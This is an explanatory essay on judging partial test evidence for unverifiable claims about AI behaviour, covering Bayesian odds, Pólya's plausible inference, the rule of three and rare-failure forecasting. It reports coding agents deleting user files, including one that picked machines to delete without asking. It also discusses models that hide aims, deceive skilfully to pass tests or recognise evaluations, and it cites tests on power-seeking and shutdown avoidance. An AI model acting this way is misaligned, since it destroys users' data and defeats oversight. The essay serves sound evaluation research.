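# Weighing partial evidence for claims about AI systems that cannot be fully verified

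## Claims that cannot be fully verified and how evidence supports them

Companies that build AI models, and the customers and governments that depend on them, act on claims about how those models behave. Many of the most important claims cannot be fully checked. For example, tests can make the claim "This model will not delete a user's files without permission" more or less believable, but they cannot settle it. Anyone who has to rely on such a claim needs a way to judge how strongly a given test result supports or undermines it. The methods for this come mostly from probability theory, and partly from mathematicians, who have long had to decide how far to trust unproved statements.

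Here, a claim is a statement that specifies an AI system, a setting and a behaviour precisely enough to be true or false. Partial evidence makes a claim more or less probable without proving or disproving it. An evaluation is a planned test of a model on chosen tasks, scored by a fixed rule. Deployment is the use of a model for real work, inside or outside the company that made it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides evidence against the file-deletion claim. It reports test results for GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026 that can act as coding agents, running commands on a user's own computer. One evaluation measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting data that the testers have planted in its way. Sol, the flagship model, scored 0.83 for avoidance, against 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The testers made these tasks awkward on purpose,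 so 0.83 is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it does refute "never" in the test setting. OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff also found a case in actual use. A user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

Outside reports followed within days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on his Mac while the agent ran in full-access mode. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI traced most of the handful of reports to the same sequence of events. The user had switched on full access with neither a sandbox (a barrier that confines a program to part of the machine) nor automatic review. The model then tried to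 set up a temporary folder by redirecting the variable that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and deleted the home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and said they should not happen at all.

Suppose one model never deletes files without permission, and a second behaves identically except that it does delete them when certain circumstances coincide. No finite list of tests can rule out every model like the second. A list that omits the coincidence gives the same results for both models, and if the testers add it, a third model could still fail under some other coincidence.

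The episode also shows why the claim needs to define permission, for example as an instruction that names the files. Someone who turns on full access has given the agent the technical ability to delete everything, and a lenient reader could call that permission. Without a definition, two people can look at the same lost folder and disagree about whether the claim failed.

### Five kinds of claim

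What could prove or refute a claim depends on its logical form, and claims about AI models come in five main forms.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do | The model can exploit this software flaw | One genuine success | Failure under every possible method |
| Never does | The model never deletes files without permission | No finite set of tests | One genuine failure |
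| Does less often than a stated rate | It does so in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions | Nothing outright; a large, representative sample can make it very probable | Nothing outright; far too many failures in a sample make it very improbable |
| Cannot do | The model cannot exploit this software flaw | Failure under every possible method | One genuine success |
| Hidden aims, future models | The model has no concealed goal; its successor will be safe | No direct observation available today | For aims, revealing behaviour, seldom conclusive; for a successor, the successor itself |

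A claim that a model can do something is relatively easy to support. A single success shows that the ability exists, provided that the scoring was right and the model had not seen the answer before. One success does not show that the model succeeds reliably or would succeed at a similar task. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much and how much more is unknown.

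To say that a model cannot do a task is to claim that it would fail with every phrasing of the request, every tool, every amount of further training and every number of attempts. Barnett and Thiergart give an older but clear example. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The first result was limited by the original scaffolding, so an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model could not exploit these flaws reliably.

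The difficulty shrinks if the claim specifies who is trying to draw out the ability. "No amateur with public access can get this model to do X" requires only that the evaluators be better than amateurs at drawing it out, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle meet such a standard for human misuse. They see no comparable standard for a model acting on its own account, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists what an evaluator must assume to move from "we found no dangerous ability" to "there is none". The assumptions are that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that a model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, independently of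 the others, all three hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The 90% is only illustrative, but the same multiplication applies to any other values.

Every coding agent can delete files, so a claim that one never does is about its behaviour rather than its ability. Engineers usually replace "never" with a rate, because a rate can be estimated from a sample. Commercial aviation, for example, works to a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites that target as an analogy but does not adopt it for AI, where there are no comparable accident records and both the failures and the conditions of use keep changing. Rates have been estimated for AI models, however. OpenAI had Sol rewrite the last reply in a sample of past conversations and estimated from the results that about 8.6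 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. Statistical rules determine how far a run of tests without failures can support a claim that a system never does something.

Hidden aims and future models share a row because neither can be observed directly. A hidden aim can be inferred only from behaviour that other aims could also produce. A future model does not exist yet, and inferring its abilities from those of a present model requires a longer chain of assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart count seven, including that a milder ability always appears before the dangerous one and that the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall within it. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, again independently, the chance that all seven hold is 48%.

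### Why full verification fails

The most obvious obstacle to full verification is the number of possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible instructions that are 20 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each position, there would be 10^20 instructions, and a laboratory running a million tests every second would need about three million years to try them all. Real coding sessions run to many thousands of tokens, and the files on the machine are also part of the input. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so testing each input once would not be enough.

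A large number of cases does not by itself rule out certainty. Mathematicians can prove statements about all whole numbers without checking each one, because they know the rule that generates them. Nobody has a rule like this to reason from for a large AI model. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers shape these systems' abilities through training, rather than writing them in, and find out afterwards what they have made. Without a proof, we are left with testing, and Navaie concludes that no finite testing programme can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. OpenAI, in a post on measuring alignment that followed its GPT-6.2 models, likewise accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible and that evaluations stand in for it.

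Some failures occur only in settings that nobody can specify in advance. The deletions of July 2026 needed several ordinary things to coincide. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 session in 20 runs with full access and no protection, that the model redirects the home folder in 1 of 200 of those, and that it then makes a mistake in 1 of 100 of those. The accident then happens once in 20 × 200 × 100 = 400,000 sessions. A test suite of 10,000 realistic sessions would contain 0.025 accidents on average, so it would almost certainly show none, but a million sessions of real use a day would produce two or three. A tester who knew the right combination of conditions could reproduce the accident in an afternoon, but the combination is hard to identify beforehand. Willison (2025) records a similar, earlier accident with another company's product, in December 2025, when Anthropic's agent Claude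 Code mistakenly included the user's home folder in a deletion command.

Some claims concern dispositions, which nobody can observe directly. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of developers who change a model's training to make it less deceptive and then notice fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. The essay compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked clean for years because his doping operation was unusually sophisticated. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, makes the problem worse.

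Finally, some tests are too dangerous to run. Car makers can crash cars to test them, and a tester can check whether an agent deletes files by running it on a disposable copy of a machine. But to test directly whether a model would take control of critical systems if it had a real opportunity, researchers would have to give it one. Navaie likewise says that researchers cannot ethically test to failure when the failure might be a civilisational catastrophe. They can imitate the opportunity, but then they have to argue that the model would treat the real one the same way.

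### Bayes's theorem in odds form

The evidence will therefore be partial. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much a piece of it should change an opinion, and the rule is easiest to see by counting.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 models, and the claim "never deletes files without permission" is true of 200 of them and false of the other 800. The tester gives all of them a set of tricky file-handling tasks. Of the 200 models for which the claim is true, 180 (90%) pass, and the rest fail because the automatic scorer sometimes wrongly records a deletion. Of the other 800, 240 (30%) pass because the tasks happen not to trigger their fault. If the tester picks a model at random from the 420 that passed, the probability that the claim is true of it is 180/420, or 43%, up from 20% before the test.

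The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here, they were 200 to 800, or 1/4, before the test and 180 to 240, or 3/4, after it. The test multiplied the odds by 3, which is 90% divided by 30%.

This holds in general. Write C for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability that C is true and E occurs is P(C) × P(E | C), where the upright bar means "given". The probability that C is false and E occurs is P(not C) × P(E | not C). Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes's theorem in odds form:

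P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 favours the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, even if it looks impressive.

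A failure on the same test has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 70%, or 1/7. Failing is thus stronger evidence against the claim than passing is for it, and a model that fails has only a 3.4% chance of being sound. If a pass would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, because the average over both outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs (42% of the models pass, 58% fail), equals the original 20%. A tester therefore cannot count both outcomes as support for the claim.

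Multiplying in one's head is awkward, so people commonly count doublings instead. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The pass provides about 1.6 bits in favour of the claim, and the failure provides about 2.8 bits against it. Ten bits multiply the odds by roughly a thousand. Bits from separate pieces of evidence add up as long as no piece makes another more or less likely once the truth of the claim is fixed, but this condition often fails.

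The theorem also clarifies the dispute over claims that a system cannot do something. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed attempt to draw out an ability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence that the ability is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attempt was to reveal the ability if it existed. If a team of evaluators would bring out an existing ability 95% of the time, their failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20 in favor of the ability being absent, which is more than four bits of evidence. If they would bring it out half the time, the ratio is 2. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that evaluators can badly overestimate their success rate, which is a reason to demand evidence for their estimate, but a failed attempt can still be informative.

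### The force of evidence and the probability of the claim

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. The claim's final probability also depends on its starting probability. The table gives the final probability for several starting probabilities and three strengths of evidence.

| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio 1 (0 bits) | Likelihood ratio 3 (1.6 bits) | Likelihood ratio 100 (6.6 bits) |
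|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

A claim can have strong evidence and still be no more than 50% likely to be true, as in the top right corner, and it can be very probable with hardly any evidence of its own. "This agent will not wipe the home folder in today's session" was very probably true of GPT-5.6 for almost every user, tested or not, because such accidents are rare. A developer who confuses the strength of the evidence with the probability of the claim may credit the latest test for the high probability of safe behaviour, when the test would have come out clean anyway. A critic who confuses them may dismiss an informative test because the claim remains doubtful after it. Someone who says a result "supports" a claim may mean that the result made the claim more probable or that the claim is now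 probable, so it helps to ask which.

### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

Mathematicians faced this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. In *Preliminary remarks on a logic of plausible inference* (1949), George Pólya argued that the inductive methods of experimental science also work in pure mathematics. His two-volume *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) examines how people form justified opinions about statements they cannot yet prove. In the preface reproduced in Cut the Knot's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, he wrote that the main thing in strict reasoning is to tell a proof from a guess, while in plausible reasoning it is "to distinguish a guess from a guess".

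Pólya's basic pattern, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* quotes, has three lines: A implies B; B is true; therefore A is more credible. His example comes from Leonhard Euler, who conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime, as in 11 = 1 + 2 × 5 and 19 = 9 + 2 × 5. If so, every whole number n is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The square must be odd, and odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8, so the prime must leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Every such prime is a sum of two squares, a² + b², so twice the prime is (a + b)² + (a − b)². This makes 8n + 3 a sum of three odd squares, which is equivalent to n being a sum of three triangular numbers. *Is it plausible* (2023) recounts that Euler believed this second statement although nobody had published a proof of it.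 Its truth made his conjecture more credible without proving it.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more credible A becomes when B turns out to be true. When A implies B, the probability of B given A is 1, so the ratio is 1 divided by the probability of B if A is false. This is never less than 1, so confirming B never makes A less credible. The ratio also explains Pólya's second pattern, that a consequence improbable in itself lends far more support when it turns out to be true. If a consequence would have an even chance of holding were A false, confirming it gives one bit of evidence for A. A chance of one in a thousand gives about ten bits, and a consequence certain to hold either way gives none.

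Numerical tests of AI models follow this pattern. The claim "The model never deletes files without permission" implies that it won't do so in any future session, so each clean session verifies a consequence. But most of these consequences are very probable even if the claim is false. Suppose the rival claim is that the model has the invented accident rate from before, one in 400,000 sessions. One clean session of ordinary use then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.0000025, which is less than four millionths of a bit of evidence. If the tester removes the protections and induces the model to redirect the home folder, where the slip happens once in 100 tries, one clean session has a ratio of about 1.01. That is still small, but it provides as much evidence as about 4,000 ordinary sessions. Pólya similarly observed that verifying a new consequence adds little if it closely resembles those already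 checked, and much if it is very different from them.

A special case is a restricted version of a general claim, so it follows from that claim and covers a whole range of cases at once. For example, analysing a sandbox might show that an agent inside it cannot touch any file outside its working folder. The general claim that the agent would leave those files alone even with full access implies this result, so the result could count as evidence for it. But the sandbox would also hold back a careless agent, so the result would have been just as likely if the general claim were false. The sandbox protects users who keep it on, but the result adds almost no support for the claim about full access.

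Pólya's third pattern replaces implication with analogy. If A resembles B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. The better-known thing is called the source and the less-known thing the target. The inference has force only if some common factor could make both true. For example, say there is an even chance that two models share a sound training method, that each is safe with probability 90% if they do and 30% if they do not, and that their safety is otherwise independent. Learning that the first is safe then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 2 for the safety of the second, which is one bit of evidence. If safety does not depend on the method, the ratio is 1 and the resemblance provides no evidence.

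People routinely draw analogies between successive models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, including those that cause data loss. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Anyone who relies on the similarity between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra has to decide whether the difference in evaluation awareness affects the property the two models are supposed to share.

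Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is odd, because a statement like Euler's conjecture is either true or false, which is not a matter of chance. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, follows Pólya in holding that mathematicians update their opinions in a broadly Bayesian way. He suggests that their probabilities refer less to whether a statement is true than to whether a reason for it is likely to exist. He connects the two with a "no-miracle" principle, that surprising statements are not true for no reason. This idea also applies fairly well to AI models, where a long record without deletions is more convincing if someone can point to what prevents them, such as training that rewarded asking first.

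### The objection that the likelihoods are subjective

These calculations require the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim were false, which often nobody can measure. In the counting example, this probability was given as 30%. For a real model, the claim could be false because of many different faults, each with its own chance of passing the test, and the overall probability depends on how much weight the assessor gives each fault. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on personal judgement, as the starting odds do.

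Suppose a test is used to assess the claim that a model has no concealed aim, and a model without one always passes. A model with a concealed aim may be clumsy, with a 10% chance of passing, or skilled at concealment and certain to pass. An assessor who thinks these two cases equally likely gives a model with a concealed aim a 55% chance of passing, so a pass supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A colleague who thinks nine in ten such models would be clumsy gets 19% and a ratio of 5.3. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how common skilled concealment is, and calculation alone cannot settle which assumption is right.

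The objection is fair, since a likelihood ratio given to two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. But the comparison is useful even without agreed figures. Both assessors have to consider how a skilled concealer would have scored, and both have to conclude that it would have passed. The pass therefore gives them no reason to favour the claim over skilled concealment, whatever weights they prefer. The comparison also shows how little repeating the test would add. For the first assessor, 91% of the suspicion left after one pass falls on the skilled concealer, so a second pass on the same test has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09. The two now know that they disagree about how common skilled concealment is, and that running the same test again will do little to settle it.

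## What a run of clean tests says about the rate of failure

Testing can support the claim that an agent deletes files without permission less often than some stated rate, and the number of tests determines how low that rate can be. The simplest case is a clean result, in which the failure the testers were looking for did not occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an agent fails with the same probability p in every session, and that the sessions are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. The agent gets through one session without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n sessions with probability (1 − p)^n. We can then ask which failure rate would have given a clean result only a 5% chance:

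(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call the formula the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon whose first 30 operations had no complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 10% at this level of confidence.

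By the same rule, 3,000 clean sessions put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on an agent's failure rate. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean sessions, and an agent with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The hypothetical accident in the previous section happened once in 400,000 sessions. A clean run of 10,000 sessions gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 120 times that rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 400,000 would take 1.2 million clean sessions.

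The probability that the true rate lies below 3/n also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests, so it can differ from the 95% confidence level, although the two are easy to confuse. Someone who began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely would end up about 95% sure that the rate is below 3/n, but someone who knew that similar agents had all failed at higher rates than this should be less sure.

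*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should start from prior knowledge rather than a supposedly neutral opinion, partly because different neutral opinions lead to conflicting estimates. For example, after 1,000 clean sessions, an assessor who started with all rates equally likely expects a failure rate of 1 in 1,002. One who started from Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice, expects about half that.

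The same paper warns that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that their pessimism compounds. Suppose a developer tests for two kinds of accident in 3,000 separate sessions each, sees neither, and adds the two bounds of 1 in 1,000 to get 2 in 1,000. If all rates were equally likely before testing, the chance that the combined rate exceeds this figure is about 1.7%, compared with 5% for each bound alone. With dozens of kinds of accident, the total becomes so pessimistic that it could lead to a good product being rejected.

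### Comparing two candidate rates

An upper bound does not show how far a clean result should move anyone's opinion. For that we need a likelihood ratio, and so a rival to compare the claim with. Let the claim be that the failure rate is p_low, and let the rival be that it is p_high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p_low) / (1 − p_high)]^n

which is roughly e raised to the power n × (p_high − p_low). The exponent is the number of extra failures that the higher rate would have produced on average, and each of these is worth about 1.44 bits. A clean result is therefore strong evidence only if the rival led us to expect several more failures than the claim did.

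*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, calculates the strength of this evidence for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the model complies with either 1 request in 1,000 or half as many. If it complies with none of the 520, the odds on the lower rate are multiplied by 1.30. This is less than 0.4 bits of evidence, and it raises an assessor's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 56%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result multiplies the odds on the lower one by 13.7, or 3.8 bits, and raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 93%. The evidence is stronger in the second case because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 requests on average, while one with a 0.1% rate would fail about half a time.

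Suppose one possible failure rate is half the other. The lower the two rates are, the more clean prompts it takes to tell them apart. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten in favour of the lower rate takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, about 4,600 when it is 1 in 1,000, and about 460,000 when it is 1 in 100,000.

### A clean result against a single failure

It seems obvious that one observed failure must tell us more than a clean result, but whether it does depends on the rates. With exactly one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is

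(p_high / p_low) × [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^(n − 1)

The first factor comes from the trial that failed and the second from all the trials that did not. The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts.

| Higher and lower rate | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.005 and 0.0025 | 1.9 bits for the lower rate | 0.9 bits for the lower rate |
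| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.4 bits for the lower rate | 0.6 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.0001 and 0.00005 | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

In the bottom row, failures are so rare at either rate that a clean result provides almost no evidence. A failure provides nearly one bit, because it is nearly twice as probable at the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.00133, or 1 in 750, and above that rate a clean result is stronger. This crossing point is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is near 7 in a million.

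In the top row, even a single failure favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. Kaur writes that at this rate the clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. That ratio is correct, but both results favour the lower rate, so neither outweighs the other in the usual sense. A single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.0027. A clean result provides more evidence for the lower rate than a single failure would provide for the higher one only when the higher rate is between 0.00133 and 0.0027.

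All of this concerns a choice between two rates. One harmful answer in 520 may favour 0.5% over 1%, but it still refutes "never".

### Tests that sound and unsound models pass equally often

The same formula applies to tests that are more demanding than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts attacks a model over several days, and that this causes 90% of unsound models and 10% of sound ones to fail. If a model does not fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favour of its being sound, or 3.2 bits of evidence. A tester using ordinary prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.0005 from one of 0.001 would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence.

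Now suppose the campaign provokes a failure from 90% of sound models as well as 90% of unsound ones, perhaps because the scorer counts any alarming sentence as a failure, however harmless. Both kinds of model then survive 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Survival is therefore no evidence of soundness, though a developer might well advertise that its model passed a test that nine in ten models fail. A harder test would not help if it lowered both pass rates equally. If 1 in 1,000 models of each kind survived, the ratio would still be 1. Repeating the test would not help either, since 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

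Evaluators usually quote how often a test catches bad models, but that rate alone is not enough to interpret a pass. Kaur proposes measuring it on a reference model known to have the fault, and also estimating how often the test fails a sound model. The second estimate is harder because it requires models that someone already has good reason to think are sound. The first can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and the reference model does not, because the test will then be less likely to expose the fault than it was in the reference model.

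### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft software ran into the limits of clean test results long before anyone tested a language model. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so running a single copy until it failed would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a precise estimate.

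A requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this rate still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also contains many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

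Repairing a program after each failure and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and just waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

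Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each repair tends to improve reliability less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time, after 40 failures, was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the clean record from before the repair is a poor guide to the repaired program. Developers who retrain an AI model after a failed test face the same problem, since the training may change more than the behaviour they meant to correct.

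Littlewood and Strigini also derived a simple rule for what to expect after a clean run. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose that the assessor initially considers all values of λ equally likely. The probability of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀), so by Bayes's theorem the assessor's opinion about λ afterwards has density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of a further t hours without failure is the average of e^(−λt) over that opinion:

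∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the assessor should expect an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure. The rule also works for sessions. After a clean test of 10,000 sessions, an assessor with no other information should give about a 1% chance to a day of a million sessions without a failure.

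One can object that nobody is that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this starting opinion rather unrealistic. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after only 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%. Nearly all of the final confidence therefore came before the test and needs some other justification, such as a good record with very similar systems.

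Engineering authorities have mostly accepted that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this limit. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand, so the rest of the plant had to be safe enough without relying on better software. In the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) still described expensive analyses that claim accidents are very improbable as "so often wrong".

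*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes similar calculations for driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

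Even that assumes the cars complete the test without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without one. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. Testers would therefore have to count deaths and compare rates, which takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than people, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

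The same method works well for common events. American drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate for driverless cars was no higher. The fleet could cover that distance in about two months.

### When trials are not independent

Engineers also hoped to get around these numbers by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible test could confirm the independence. If joint failures really occurred once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as often as predicted, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. In an experiment by Knight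 and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

AI evaluations have this problem whenever their prompts resemble one another. Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its paraphrases too. Suppose the prompts fall into groups of m, and the correlation between the outcomes of any two prompts in the same group is ρ. If each outcome has variance v, the variance of a group's total is mv + m(m − 1)ρv, compared with mv for independent prompts. The variance is therefore multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by this factor.

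With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in formulas for independent trials gives only a rough approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation itself for exact work. In the extreme case, where all prompts in a group always have the same outcome, 520 prompts in 20 groups count as exactly 20, and the bound rises to 14%.

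Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar difficulty. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful reply. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, likewise count as one trial. A second trial requires starting the whole campaign again, preferably with a different expert.

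### Forecasting rare failures from commoner ones

So far, each trial has counted only as a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information out of each prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal in one test might draw a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Researchers can calculate it for a fixed answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token, even if the answer never appears. Two prompts that both passed may therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer.

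Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment from how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the sample grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

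If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the straight line implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. For example, if Q(100) is 10^−8 and Q(1,000) is 10^−6, multiplying n by ten has multiplied the exponent by 3/4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, as the method assumes, Q(10,000) will be 10^−4.5 and Q(100,000) will be about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400.

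The team tested the extreme-value method on several Claude models, using prompts meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

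A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions given to the model. A case counted as hard if no instructions in the sample made the bad choice more likely than not. In hard cases, forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set of instructions were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. When the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one fixed answer, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

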